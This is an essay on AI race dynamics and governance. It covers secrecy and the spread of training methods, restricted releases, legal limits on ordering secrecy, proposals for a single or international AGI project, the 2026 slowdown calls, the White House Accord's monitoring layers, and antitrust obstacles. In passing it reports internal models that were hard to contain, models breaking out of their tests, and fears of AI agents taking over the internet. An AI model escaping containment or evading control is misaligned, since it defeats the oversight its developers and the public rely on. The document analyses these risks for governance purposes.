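In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, the first widely used reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI said it trained the model with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many solutions and learns from those that succeed, but didn't publish the details. It also hid the model's full reasoning from users, partly for competitive reasons.

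In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model comparable to OpenAI's o1-preview, and published its training method. Raschka puts R1 130 days behind, which is exactly the time between the two releases. OpenAI's real lead was longer, since reporters were already writing about its secret reasoning project, then known as Q*, in November 2023. Counting from then, the lead would be about fourteen months, most of it before the public could use the model. Releasing o1-preview showed competitors that the approach worked and gave them a score to aim for.

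R1 may not have matched OpenAI's model. Cloutier and colleagues say that "no one actually used R1" for economically valuable work, unlike the open-weight models of summer 2026. But R1's release made the method public, so every developer could build on it.

### How secrets get out

Rivals can make a discovery themselves instead of stealing it, and with several rivals this can happen quickly. Suppose each of four rivals would take two years on average to make a discovery, with the same chance of success every month. The first to succeed would take 24/4 = 6 months on average, and the chance that the secret would last a year is e^(−12/6), or about 14 percent. With only one such rival, the chance would be 61 percent. The real chances may be lower, because a discovery often becomes possible for everyone at about the same time, when models or computers get good enough.

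Arrow's point that employees take knowledge with them matters especially in California, where most of the leading American developers are based. The state doesn't enforce most agreements that forbid people to work for a competitor. A company can still sue over stolen files, but researchers who leave will remember which experiments failed.

Researchers often want to publish their work. Bostrom observed in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) that publishing helps researchers build a reputation, so companies that want the best people have a reason to allow it. Google, for example, published the transformer. Leading companies now publish much less about their best models, but a few competitors that do publish, such as DeepSeek, are enough to spread a method.

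A company can also learn from a competitor's product by sending it many questions and training its own model on the answers, a method called distillation. Distillation can copy much of what the competitor's model does at a small fraction of the cost, though it doesn't reveal how the competitor trained it. In January 2025 OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models.

Theft is the fastest way to get a secret model, because a trained model is a very large file. In 2024 American prosecutors charged a Google engineer, Linwei Ding, with copying more than 500 confidential files about the company's AI chips and data centres while secretly working with Chinese companies. Someone who stole a model's parameters would have its abilities immediately, although running it would still take a lot of compute.

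Keeping a model inside the company prevents distillation by outsiders, but it doesn't stop any of the other routes.

### Restricted models

Companies have mostly limited access to their models in order to give others time to prepare. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2 because it feared people would use the model to write fake news and spam. Two graduate students reproduced it that August, and OpenAI released the full version in November. By then OpenAI had found no strong evidence of misuse, so the delay may not have been necessary, but nobody could have known that in advance.

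Since then, the main concern has moved to hacking. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organizations, including large software companies, so that they could find and fix flaws in their software before attackers had a similar tool. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that OpenAI initially kept its Astra model's strongest hacking abilities for trusted testers as it prepared to release the model widely in September. Google also gave Gemini 4 Argon to partners about two weeks before releasing it to the public.

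Defenders had little time to prepare. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) says that Kimi matched Mythos 5, Anthropic's model from June, on three new simulated networks. If Mythos 5 is at least as good at hacking as the April preview, defenders had about seven months before anyone could download a comparable model. AISI's July study had found that open-weight models' safeguards hardly hindered its tests, and a developer can't take back weights once it has published them.

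These restrictions helped with safety because defenders could use the stronger models while most attackers couldn't. But developers kept training more capable models, so the restrictions gave other people time without slowing the race.

### Models that stay inside the company

On 24 November 2026, Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest models. Both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones, and some of these had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. Employees were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. OpenAI said that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that the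 company might slow down or hold back.

Anthropic's point is a good one. An internal model can't help a criminal outside the company, but it may write the company's code, run its experiments and have access to its computers. If the model is hard to control, using it this way is dangerous. The company could also use it to build a successor faster, so the public would see a pause in releases while the race continued inside the company. As with any secret method, independent researchers couldn't check the model for flaws, and competitors couldn't see whether the company was holding back.

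VandeHei reports that the NSA examines unreleased AI models more thoroughly than people realize and sometimes delays them, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. He compares this to "a secret regulatory regime". If he is right, the government is already delaying some models, but outsiders can't tell which ones, for how long or whether the delays have made them safer.

### Can the US government order secrecy?

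The government reportedly only asked for a pause, and it might have had trouble ordering one. Under the executive order on classified information, officials can classify only what the government owns, produces or controls. That normally excludes research a company pays for itself. Congress has made exceptions, notably for patent applications and nuclear weapons. Under the atomic energy laws, information about bomb design is secret from the moment someone thinks of it, even if that person has never worked for the government. No similar law covers AI.

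If Congress passed such a law, the law would have to satisfy the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. Courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, orders that forbid people to publish something instead of punishing them afterwards. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, because the government hadn't justified such an order.

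The closest precedent for blocking publication of a dangerous technical finding is from 1979. A federal judge in Wisconsin temporarily stopped *The Progressive*, a political magazine, from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, though the writer had never had access to classified documents. The government dropped the case six months later, after a newspaper printed a letter containing similar information. No higher court decided whether the order was constitutional. The case suggests that a judge may block publication when the danger is extreme, but that such an order is of little use once other people can work out the secret.

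Cryptographers have fought government limits on publishing their work before. In 1978 the NSA had a secrecy order placed on a patent application by George Davida, a computer scientist in Wisconsin, but the government withdrew it within months after protests. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, then a graduate student, challenged rules that required a licence before he could put encryption code online. An appeals panel ruled in 1999 that the code was speech and the rules were an unlawful prior restraint. The full court withdrew that decision to rehear the case, and the government then relaxed the rules, so the courts never settled the question.

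A paper that explains an attack on a cipher would probably get strong protection as speech. A model's parameters are a harder case, because they are billions of numbers that people run and hardly ever read. Training a model looks more like conduct than speech, so a law limiting training would probably be easier to defend than one banning publication of the results. The government would still need clear authority from Congress, since courts no longer defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous law. It would also have to give companies fair notice and a chance to object. A narrow, temporary order that a judge could quickly review would have the best chance of surviving a court challenge.

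The government can avoid most of these problems by getting companies to agree. In 1980 the Supreme Court enforced a contract that required a former CIA officer to submit his writing for review before publication. An AI company could accept similar terms in exchange for government work or access to secret information. A company that needs the government's contracts and goodwill may also find an informal request hard to refuse. No court reviews a request that a company accepts, so secrecy is easier to get by informal request than by lawful order, and harder for the public to challenge.

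### Bostrom on openness

Bostrom's 2017 paper is the best-known earlier analysis of whether AI developers should share their work. He wrote it when the leading companies still published most of their research. He used "openness" mainly to mean releasing code and publishing ideas as soon as practicable, but he stressed that a developer can be open about some things and secret about others.

Bostrom expected openness to speed up AI progress a little in the short term, because more people could use existing methods at almost no cost. The long-term effect was less clear. A company that can't profit from an idea may spend less on research. But sharing prevents duplicated work, and the inventor of a published idea still has a head start while others learn to use it. Publishing an idea may also make something else the company sells more valuable. Bostrom thought a single developer choosing to be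 more open would probably speed up progress, but a rule forcing everyone to be open might speed it up or slow it down.

Bostrom worried most about the period when developers were close to very advanced AI. Openness about code, scientific ideas and possibly capabilities could then keep competitors so close together that, as in his model with Armstrong and Shulman, none could be very cautious and still win. Secrecy might preserve a safer lead, but it also makes a small group more likely to monopolize the benefits. Bostrom added that the answer may depend on whose interests count, because people alive today would gain from getting advanced AI sooner, while future generations have more to lose from a catastrophe.

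Gan and Bostrom consider different degrees of openness. In Gan's model, complete openness makes the race safer because it leaves no lead to compete for. Bostrom considers ordinary openness, where developers share a lot but can still get slightly ahead. His case for secrecy requires a lead long enough to be useful and a leader willing to use it for safety. Leading developers have become much more secretive since he wrote, yet the best open-weight models are only months behind.

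Bostrom thought openness about safety measures and goals was plausibly good for both present and future people. Anthropic and OpenAI roughly followed this advice in December when they told the public that weaknesses existed and how to prepare for them, but kept the methods secret. Bostrom also wanted outsiders to help with a developer's safety work and supervise its plans. The NSA may be doing some of this with unreleased models, but if so, it is working in secret and without independent researchers.

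## Proposals for a single AI project or an agreed pace

The motive for most of the control described so far was profit or military advantage. Some people now propose creating exclusive control for safety, by merging the leading AI developers into a single project with no rival to beat. Others would keep the companies separate and have them agree on a slower pace. That would concentrate less power, but each company would have to trust the others to keep to the agreement.

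### One Western project

In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson compare having several competing Western developers with merging them into a single project that works closely with the US government. They think it is very unclear which would be better, but lean against the merger because it would put too much power in one place.

A merger would reduce racing among Western developers, though perhaps not by much. Teams inside the project might still compete, and governments could restrain separate companies through regulation instead. Competition also has some benefits, because it leads companies to look for flaws in one another's systems, publish safety research to appear responsible, and build safer products if customers can tell the difference.

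A single project could slow the race with China or intensify it. Pooling the West's chips might give the United States a longer lead, which it could use to pause at the most dangerous stage, when AI is passing human ability. But China might respond by pooling its own chips, or by blockading Taiwan to cut off the American supply. The merged project might also be bureaucratic and less inventive. And if politicians had justified the project as a way to beat China, they would find it hard to defend a pause, however long the lead.

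The effect on security is just as uncertain. A single project would have fewer systems to defend and could use the government's best protection, but it would be a more tempting target, and spies would probably go after it sooner. Hadshar and Davidson think the government could protect several companies well enough if it chose to.

They are more confident that a merger would concentrate power. If a company today secretly trained a model to serve its owners' interests, its rivals would have the skill and the motive to expose it. A single project would have no such rivals. It also wouldn't need to sell its best model to compete, so it could keep that model for itself and leave everyone else with weaker ones. A president can work much more closely with one project than with several, so the project and the government would be less of a check on each other. In the worst case, a small group could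 use the project to seize power permanently.

A law could require the project to sell access widely and forbid it from lobbying or investing in the media. Hadshar and Davidson doubt that such rules would remain effective. A company with competitors has to sell its products to stay in business, whereas the project would follow a rule only as long as someone could enforce it.

Hadshar and Davidson disagree with people who say a merger is coming anyway because training will become too expensive for more than one developer. If training cost $500 billion and the resulting AI earned $1.2 trillion (both figures are invented), two developers could each pay for their own training, split the revenue equally and still make $100 billion each. The example is a little optimistic, since competition would also push prices down, but it shows that high costs alone don't lead to a monopoly.

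### Does this undervalue the danger of losing control?

The best reply to Hadshar and Davidson is that they worry too little about AI escaping human control. They put the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI, meaning AI with goals its developers didn't intend, at less than 10 percent. If it is that low with several developers, a merger can't reduce it by more than 10 percentage points, and a fairly small increase in the risk of dictatorship could cancel the gain. In Gan's main scenario, a common rule for all developers cuts the chance of catastrophe by 69 percentage points. Anyone who believed that figure might accept a merger that made a lasting dictatorship 20 points more likely. So much of the disagreement about a single project is about how dangerous AI is. Hadshar and Davidson acknowledge that they could be wrong about this, and say they haven't modelled the trade-off.

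They also thought it "pretty feasible" to regulate the race among Western companies, but that looks less feasible now. When the heads of the leading companies called for a slowdown in September 2026, President Trump rejected regulation, as Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*. This helps the case for a merger less than it might seem, because the same government would probably oversee the single project, and if it won't restrain several companies, it may not run one project carefully either.

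### One body trains the models, many companies sell them

Hadshar and Davidson suggest a compromise. A central project would do only safety testing and pre-training, the first stage of training, when a model learns from enormous amounts of data. The project would have to share models close to its best with many private companies, which would fine-tune them (train them further for particular uses) and compete to sell them. Nobody would race to build the base model, and customers would still have a choice of sellers.

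But pre-training is no longer the only way to make a model much more capable. OpenAI's o1-preview and DeepSeek's R1 owed their reasoning ability largely to reinforcement learning done after pre-training. If the companies could do the reinforcement learning themselves, they could still race over it. If the central project did it too, the companies would have less to compete on, but the project would have more power and would always have a better model than the ones it shared.

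Another of their designs keeps the developers separate but requires them to get a central body's approval before training a much more capable AI. This body would need inspectors but no models of its own, so it would have less power to abuse. It could still favour one company over another.

They also propose limiting a leader's advantage by requiring it to sell rivals the parameters of models trained with a tenth of the effective compute used for its best model. This would make it harder for any developer to dominate, but it would also keep competitors close together, which makes the race more dangerous in the model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman. A safeguard against concentrated power can therefore make racing worse unless something else limits everyone's speed.

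### An international project

If the main fear is that one government would control the project, several governments could share it. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* sets out a detailed plan modelled on Intelsat, the organization that countries formed in 1964 to run communications satellites together. The plan's two main goals are to give the project a monopoly on developing AGI, at least for a while, and to stop the leading country from becoming a dictatorship. The author sees great value in being able to pause development, even if each pause lasted only a few months.

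The nine founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The last four are included because the chip industry depends on what they supply. Other countries, including China, could join later. The project would hire one or more companies to build the AI. Members would need its permission to train a model with more than 10²⁷ calculations, which is about ten months' work for 100,000 H100s running at 40 percent of their top speed.

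| Owner | Share of the project |
|---|---|
| United States | 52% |
| The eight other founding members together | 15% |
| All countries in good standing | 10% |
| Later members and companies that buy shares | 23% |

Votes would be proportional to ownership, except that companies would get none. With 52 percent, the United States could make ordinary decisions alone. Major decisions, such as when to release a model or which company to hire, would need two-thirds of the votes. The United States would need another 14.7 percentage points to reach that threshold, which is nearly all of the other eight founders' combined share.

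That protection would fail if companies bought the whole 23 percent and only voting shares counted. The United States would then have 52 of the remaining 77 percentage points, or 68 percent of the votes, and could make major decisions alone too. The plan's summary prevents this by also requiring two-thirds of the founding members to agree, so that any four of the nine could block a decision. The draft treaty leaves out this condition, although it is probably the plan's most important provision for the smaller countries.

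The plan also gives members physical means of control. Half the computing power would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding member would have access to switches that shut down the data centres. The project would encrypt its models and divide them among the founders, perhaps by a method called secret sharing. In the simplest version, the secret is the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis, and each country gets one point on the line. If the line is *y* = 7 + 3*x*, the secret is 7, and one country might get (1, 10) and another (2, 13). One point alone reveals nothing about the secret, because lines through it can cross the axis at any height, but any two points are enough to work it out. With a curve instead of a line, the method can require six countries to cooperate. Secret sharing protects stored copies better than running ones, because somebody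 has to put the model together to run it.

The author suggests that the United States might agree to this in order to share the cost, attract foreign researchers and secure its chip supply. The other countries could also put pressure on it by threatening to withhold what they make, such as Dutch lithography machines. Countries that stayed out could still share the profits if they didn't train large models or attack the members. Those that broke these conditions would lose all trade in AI.

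The plan is weakest on China, which could buy shares but could never outvote the United States. The Soviet Union refused a somewhat similar bargain when it rejected the Baruch Plan. The author has since become more hesitant about the whole plan, partly because ordinary commercial incentives may be enough to make AI safe.

### The calls to slow down in 2026

Nobody has merged the leading developers, but in 2026 many of their employees and executives said they wanted to slow down. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which 1,386 employees of frontier companies signed in July, says that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI research, but does not ask for a slowdown itself. In August, OpenAI said it would slow work on its Astra model because of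 cybersecurity concerns.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further on 12 September, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models" (Amodei, 2026). *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* reports his fear that a swarm of AI agents could take over the entire internet within six to twelve months (Berkowitz, 2026). He promised to give outside evaluators the same access to Anthropic's systems as its employees have, and asked other companies to do likewise. He also wanted democratic countries to agree on safety standards and then coordinate with authoritarian governments.

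Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceX's AI company and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all responded favourably that day. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reports that the four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Altman also promised to give outside evaluators access.

### The White House Accord

The government's main response was the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump signed on 29 September with leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of control:

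1. The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and in use.
2. A separate team inside the company checks that this monitoring works and that somebody fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks the controls as well.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives everyone's reports and makes sure that the company acts on them.

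The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. The Accord creates no legal requirements, carries no penalties, and does not limit how fast anyone may develop AI. Trump called it "morally binding" and told the companies to police themselves. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Amodei stressed it was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility.

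The four layers could catch some dangerous mistakes, such as models breaking out of their tests, a problem three signatories had recently reported. They do little about racing, because a company that is free to choose its speed has as much reason to hurry as before, as Gan's model suggests. Outside auditors could in principle reassure each company that the others were holding back, which Fudenberg and Koh think would help. But under the Accord, the auditors report to each company's own board, so its rivals learn nothing from the audits.

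The political scientist Dave Karpf had already made a related point about Amodei's offer to let in evaluators. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), he writes that bank regulators have an effect only because the government can impose serious penalties. In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed principles for an AI law.

### Who gains from a freeze?

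Allyn (2026) reports in *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* that critics soon objected to a slowdown, fearing it would strengthen the leading companies just as many others were trying to catch up. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya accused Amodei of making a case for concentrating power in Anthropic. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial pressure makes AI more dangerous, but notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. He argues that nobody should rely on the industry to restrain itself.

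Whether a freeze protects the leading laboratories depends on who it binds and how. If only the four biggest laboratories slowed down, their followers would catch up. Followers would also catch up under a rule that stopped everyone at a fixed level of capability, because they could keep going until they reached it. The leaders would gain most from a rule that slowed every company equally, or from tests too expensive for small companies to afford. They would also gain from a ban on open-weight models. Critics are right to look closely at these details, but a rule that benefits a company can also make people safer.

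China had a different objection. Amodei had written that a Chinese lead in AI would be a grave danger to the world, and Anthropic's head of public policy asked the government to block sales of the most advanced chips to China. Beijing called the proposals "fearmongering" from a "Cold War playbook", according to TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier*. To China, the offer must have looked like a request to slow down while staying behind. Trump refused for the opposite reason, saying the United States was ahead and he wanted to keep it that way.

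The United States and China could each be waiting for the other to slow down first. An agreement would probably have to offer China something it wants, such as chips or a real share of control, in exchange for inspections. The American companies could slow down without China for a few months, but they would lose more of their lead the longer they did so.

### The antitrust obstacle

American companies may also break the law if they agree to slow down. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements as illegal almost automatically, such as those between competitors to fix prices or limit output. They judge most others by the "rule of reason", which weighs the harm to competition against the benefits to it. An agreement to develop better safety tests would probably pass, but one to release models more slowly looks much more like a limit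 on output.

Courts may not accept safety as a defence for an agreement to limit competition. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had forbidden its members to bid against one another on price. The engineers argued that competition would lead to cheap and dangerous buildings. The court rejected this because Congress had already decided in favour of competition and the engineers couldn't overrule it. AI developers who said that competition was making their products dangerous would be making much the same argument.

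On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI company. They claimed that the companies' executives had illegally agreed to slow down, and that this would reduce the value of paid subscriptions. Huamani reports that the subscribers don't object to any company slowing down on its own, or to the companies asking Congress for regulation. A court will have to decide whether a few approving social media posts amount to an agreement.

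The companies have asked for protection from antitrust law. Amodei wanted a "narrow waiver" for certain safety conversations, whereas Altman thought companies could begin some of the work without an exemption. The industry's later requests seem to have been wider. According to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, AI companies approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. The administration called this "moat-digging", meaning that it would make it harder for others to compete with them. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the companies' sincerity. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a "ruse", and Republican senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world"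 in which he would agree to it.

Antitrust experts mostly favor more modest measures. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, surveyed specialists it doesn't name for *AI & Antitrust* (2026), and their most common view was that the companies need guidance but no exemption from antitrust law. One expert noted that industries have often used safety as a cover for standards that hurt competitors. Several suggested business review letters, in which the Justice Department says whether it currently intends to challenge a plan. The lawyer Evan Miller likewise argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests.

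These remedies suit shared tests and reports of accidents better than an agreed speed limit. A business review letter doesn't bind private plaintiffs, so it wouldn't have prevented the subscribers' lawsuit. The simplest answer is for Congress to set the limit itself, though that requires a government that wants to slow down. Companies that obey a law don't need an agreement with one another, and elected officials would decide the limit instead of the companies.

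### Is the delay worth it?

The moral case for waiting is that a catastrophe might be permanent, while waiting would only delay most of the benefits. Amodei believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if developers used it to make AI safer. He also takes the harm of waiting seriously. He hopes AI will cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

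About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would prevent half of those deaths, delaying it by a year would mean 30 million more deaths. With about 8.3 billion people alive, each percentage point off the chance of human extinction saves 83 million lives on average. By this rough calculation, the delay is worth it if it lowers that chance by more than about 0.36 points, even if future generations count for nothing. If AI would save fewer people in its first years, an even smaller reduction would be enough.

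The calculation assumes that developers use the year to make AI safer. It also leaves out the harm a monopoly can do. High prices are probably the least serious harm, because a government could cap them or require the monopolist to license its models. Political power is harder to deal with, since a project that controlled the most capable AI might influence the officials who were supposed to regulate it.

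A single project would also have no competitors to catch its mistakes. When several companies use different safety methods, one may find a flaw that the others missed. A sole developer that wrongly believed its method worked would apply it to every advanced model in the world. This risk is greater when researchers know little about making AI safe, as is the case now. However, competitors that copy one another's methods can miss the same flaws, and if there are several developers, carelessness by any one of them could cause a catastrophe.

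An enforced speed limit on several developers therefore seems better than a merger, if governments can establish one. It would provide some of the extra time a merger would, without removing the rivals who might notice a mistake. A monopoly becomes easier to defend if a speed limit proves impossible and the danger is high, but people who support it for that reason should explain what would check the monopolist's conduct.

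### Which safeguards would be enough?

An acceptable monopoly would need to end on a fixed date unless legislators renewed it. The Intelsat plan has a similar limit, since members must replace its interim founding treaty within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes first. Outside evaluators would need full access and the right to publish their findings, not just report them to the project's managers. Other companies would need access to models near the frontier, on terms the project couldn't change by itself. The project would also have to stay out of politics.

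Courts and legislatures could enforce the checks on the project at the beginning. Hadshar and Davidson haven't seen a convincing account of what would stop the project from ignoring those checks once it had become very powerful. By then, only somebody who held something the project needed could restrain it, such as a chip supplier, or a government that held part of the decryption key or had a data centre on its territory. These arrangements would have to be in place before the project got far ahead, because it would have little reason to accept them afterwards.

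Even physical controls have limits. A shutdown switch can stop a project but can't make it behave well, and leaders would hesitate to use it if their hospitals and armies depended on the AI. The United States might also refuse to let foreign governments switch off data centres on its soil. Forethought's plan for an international project includes a milder version for that case, in which each founding member owns some of the chips and can destroy only its own. If the other founders owned the half of the chips outside the United States and destroyed them, the Americans would still have the other half.
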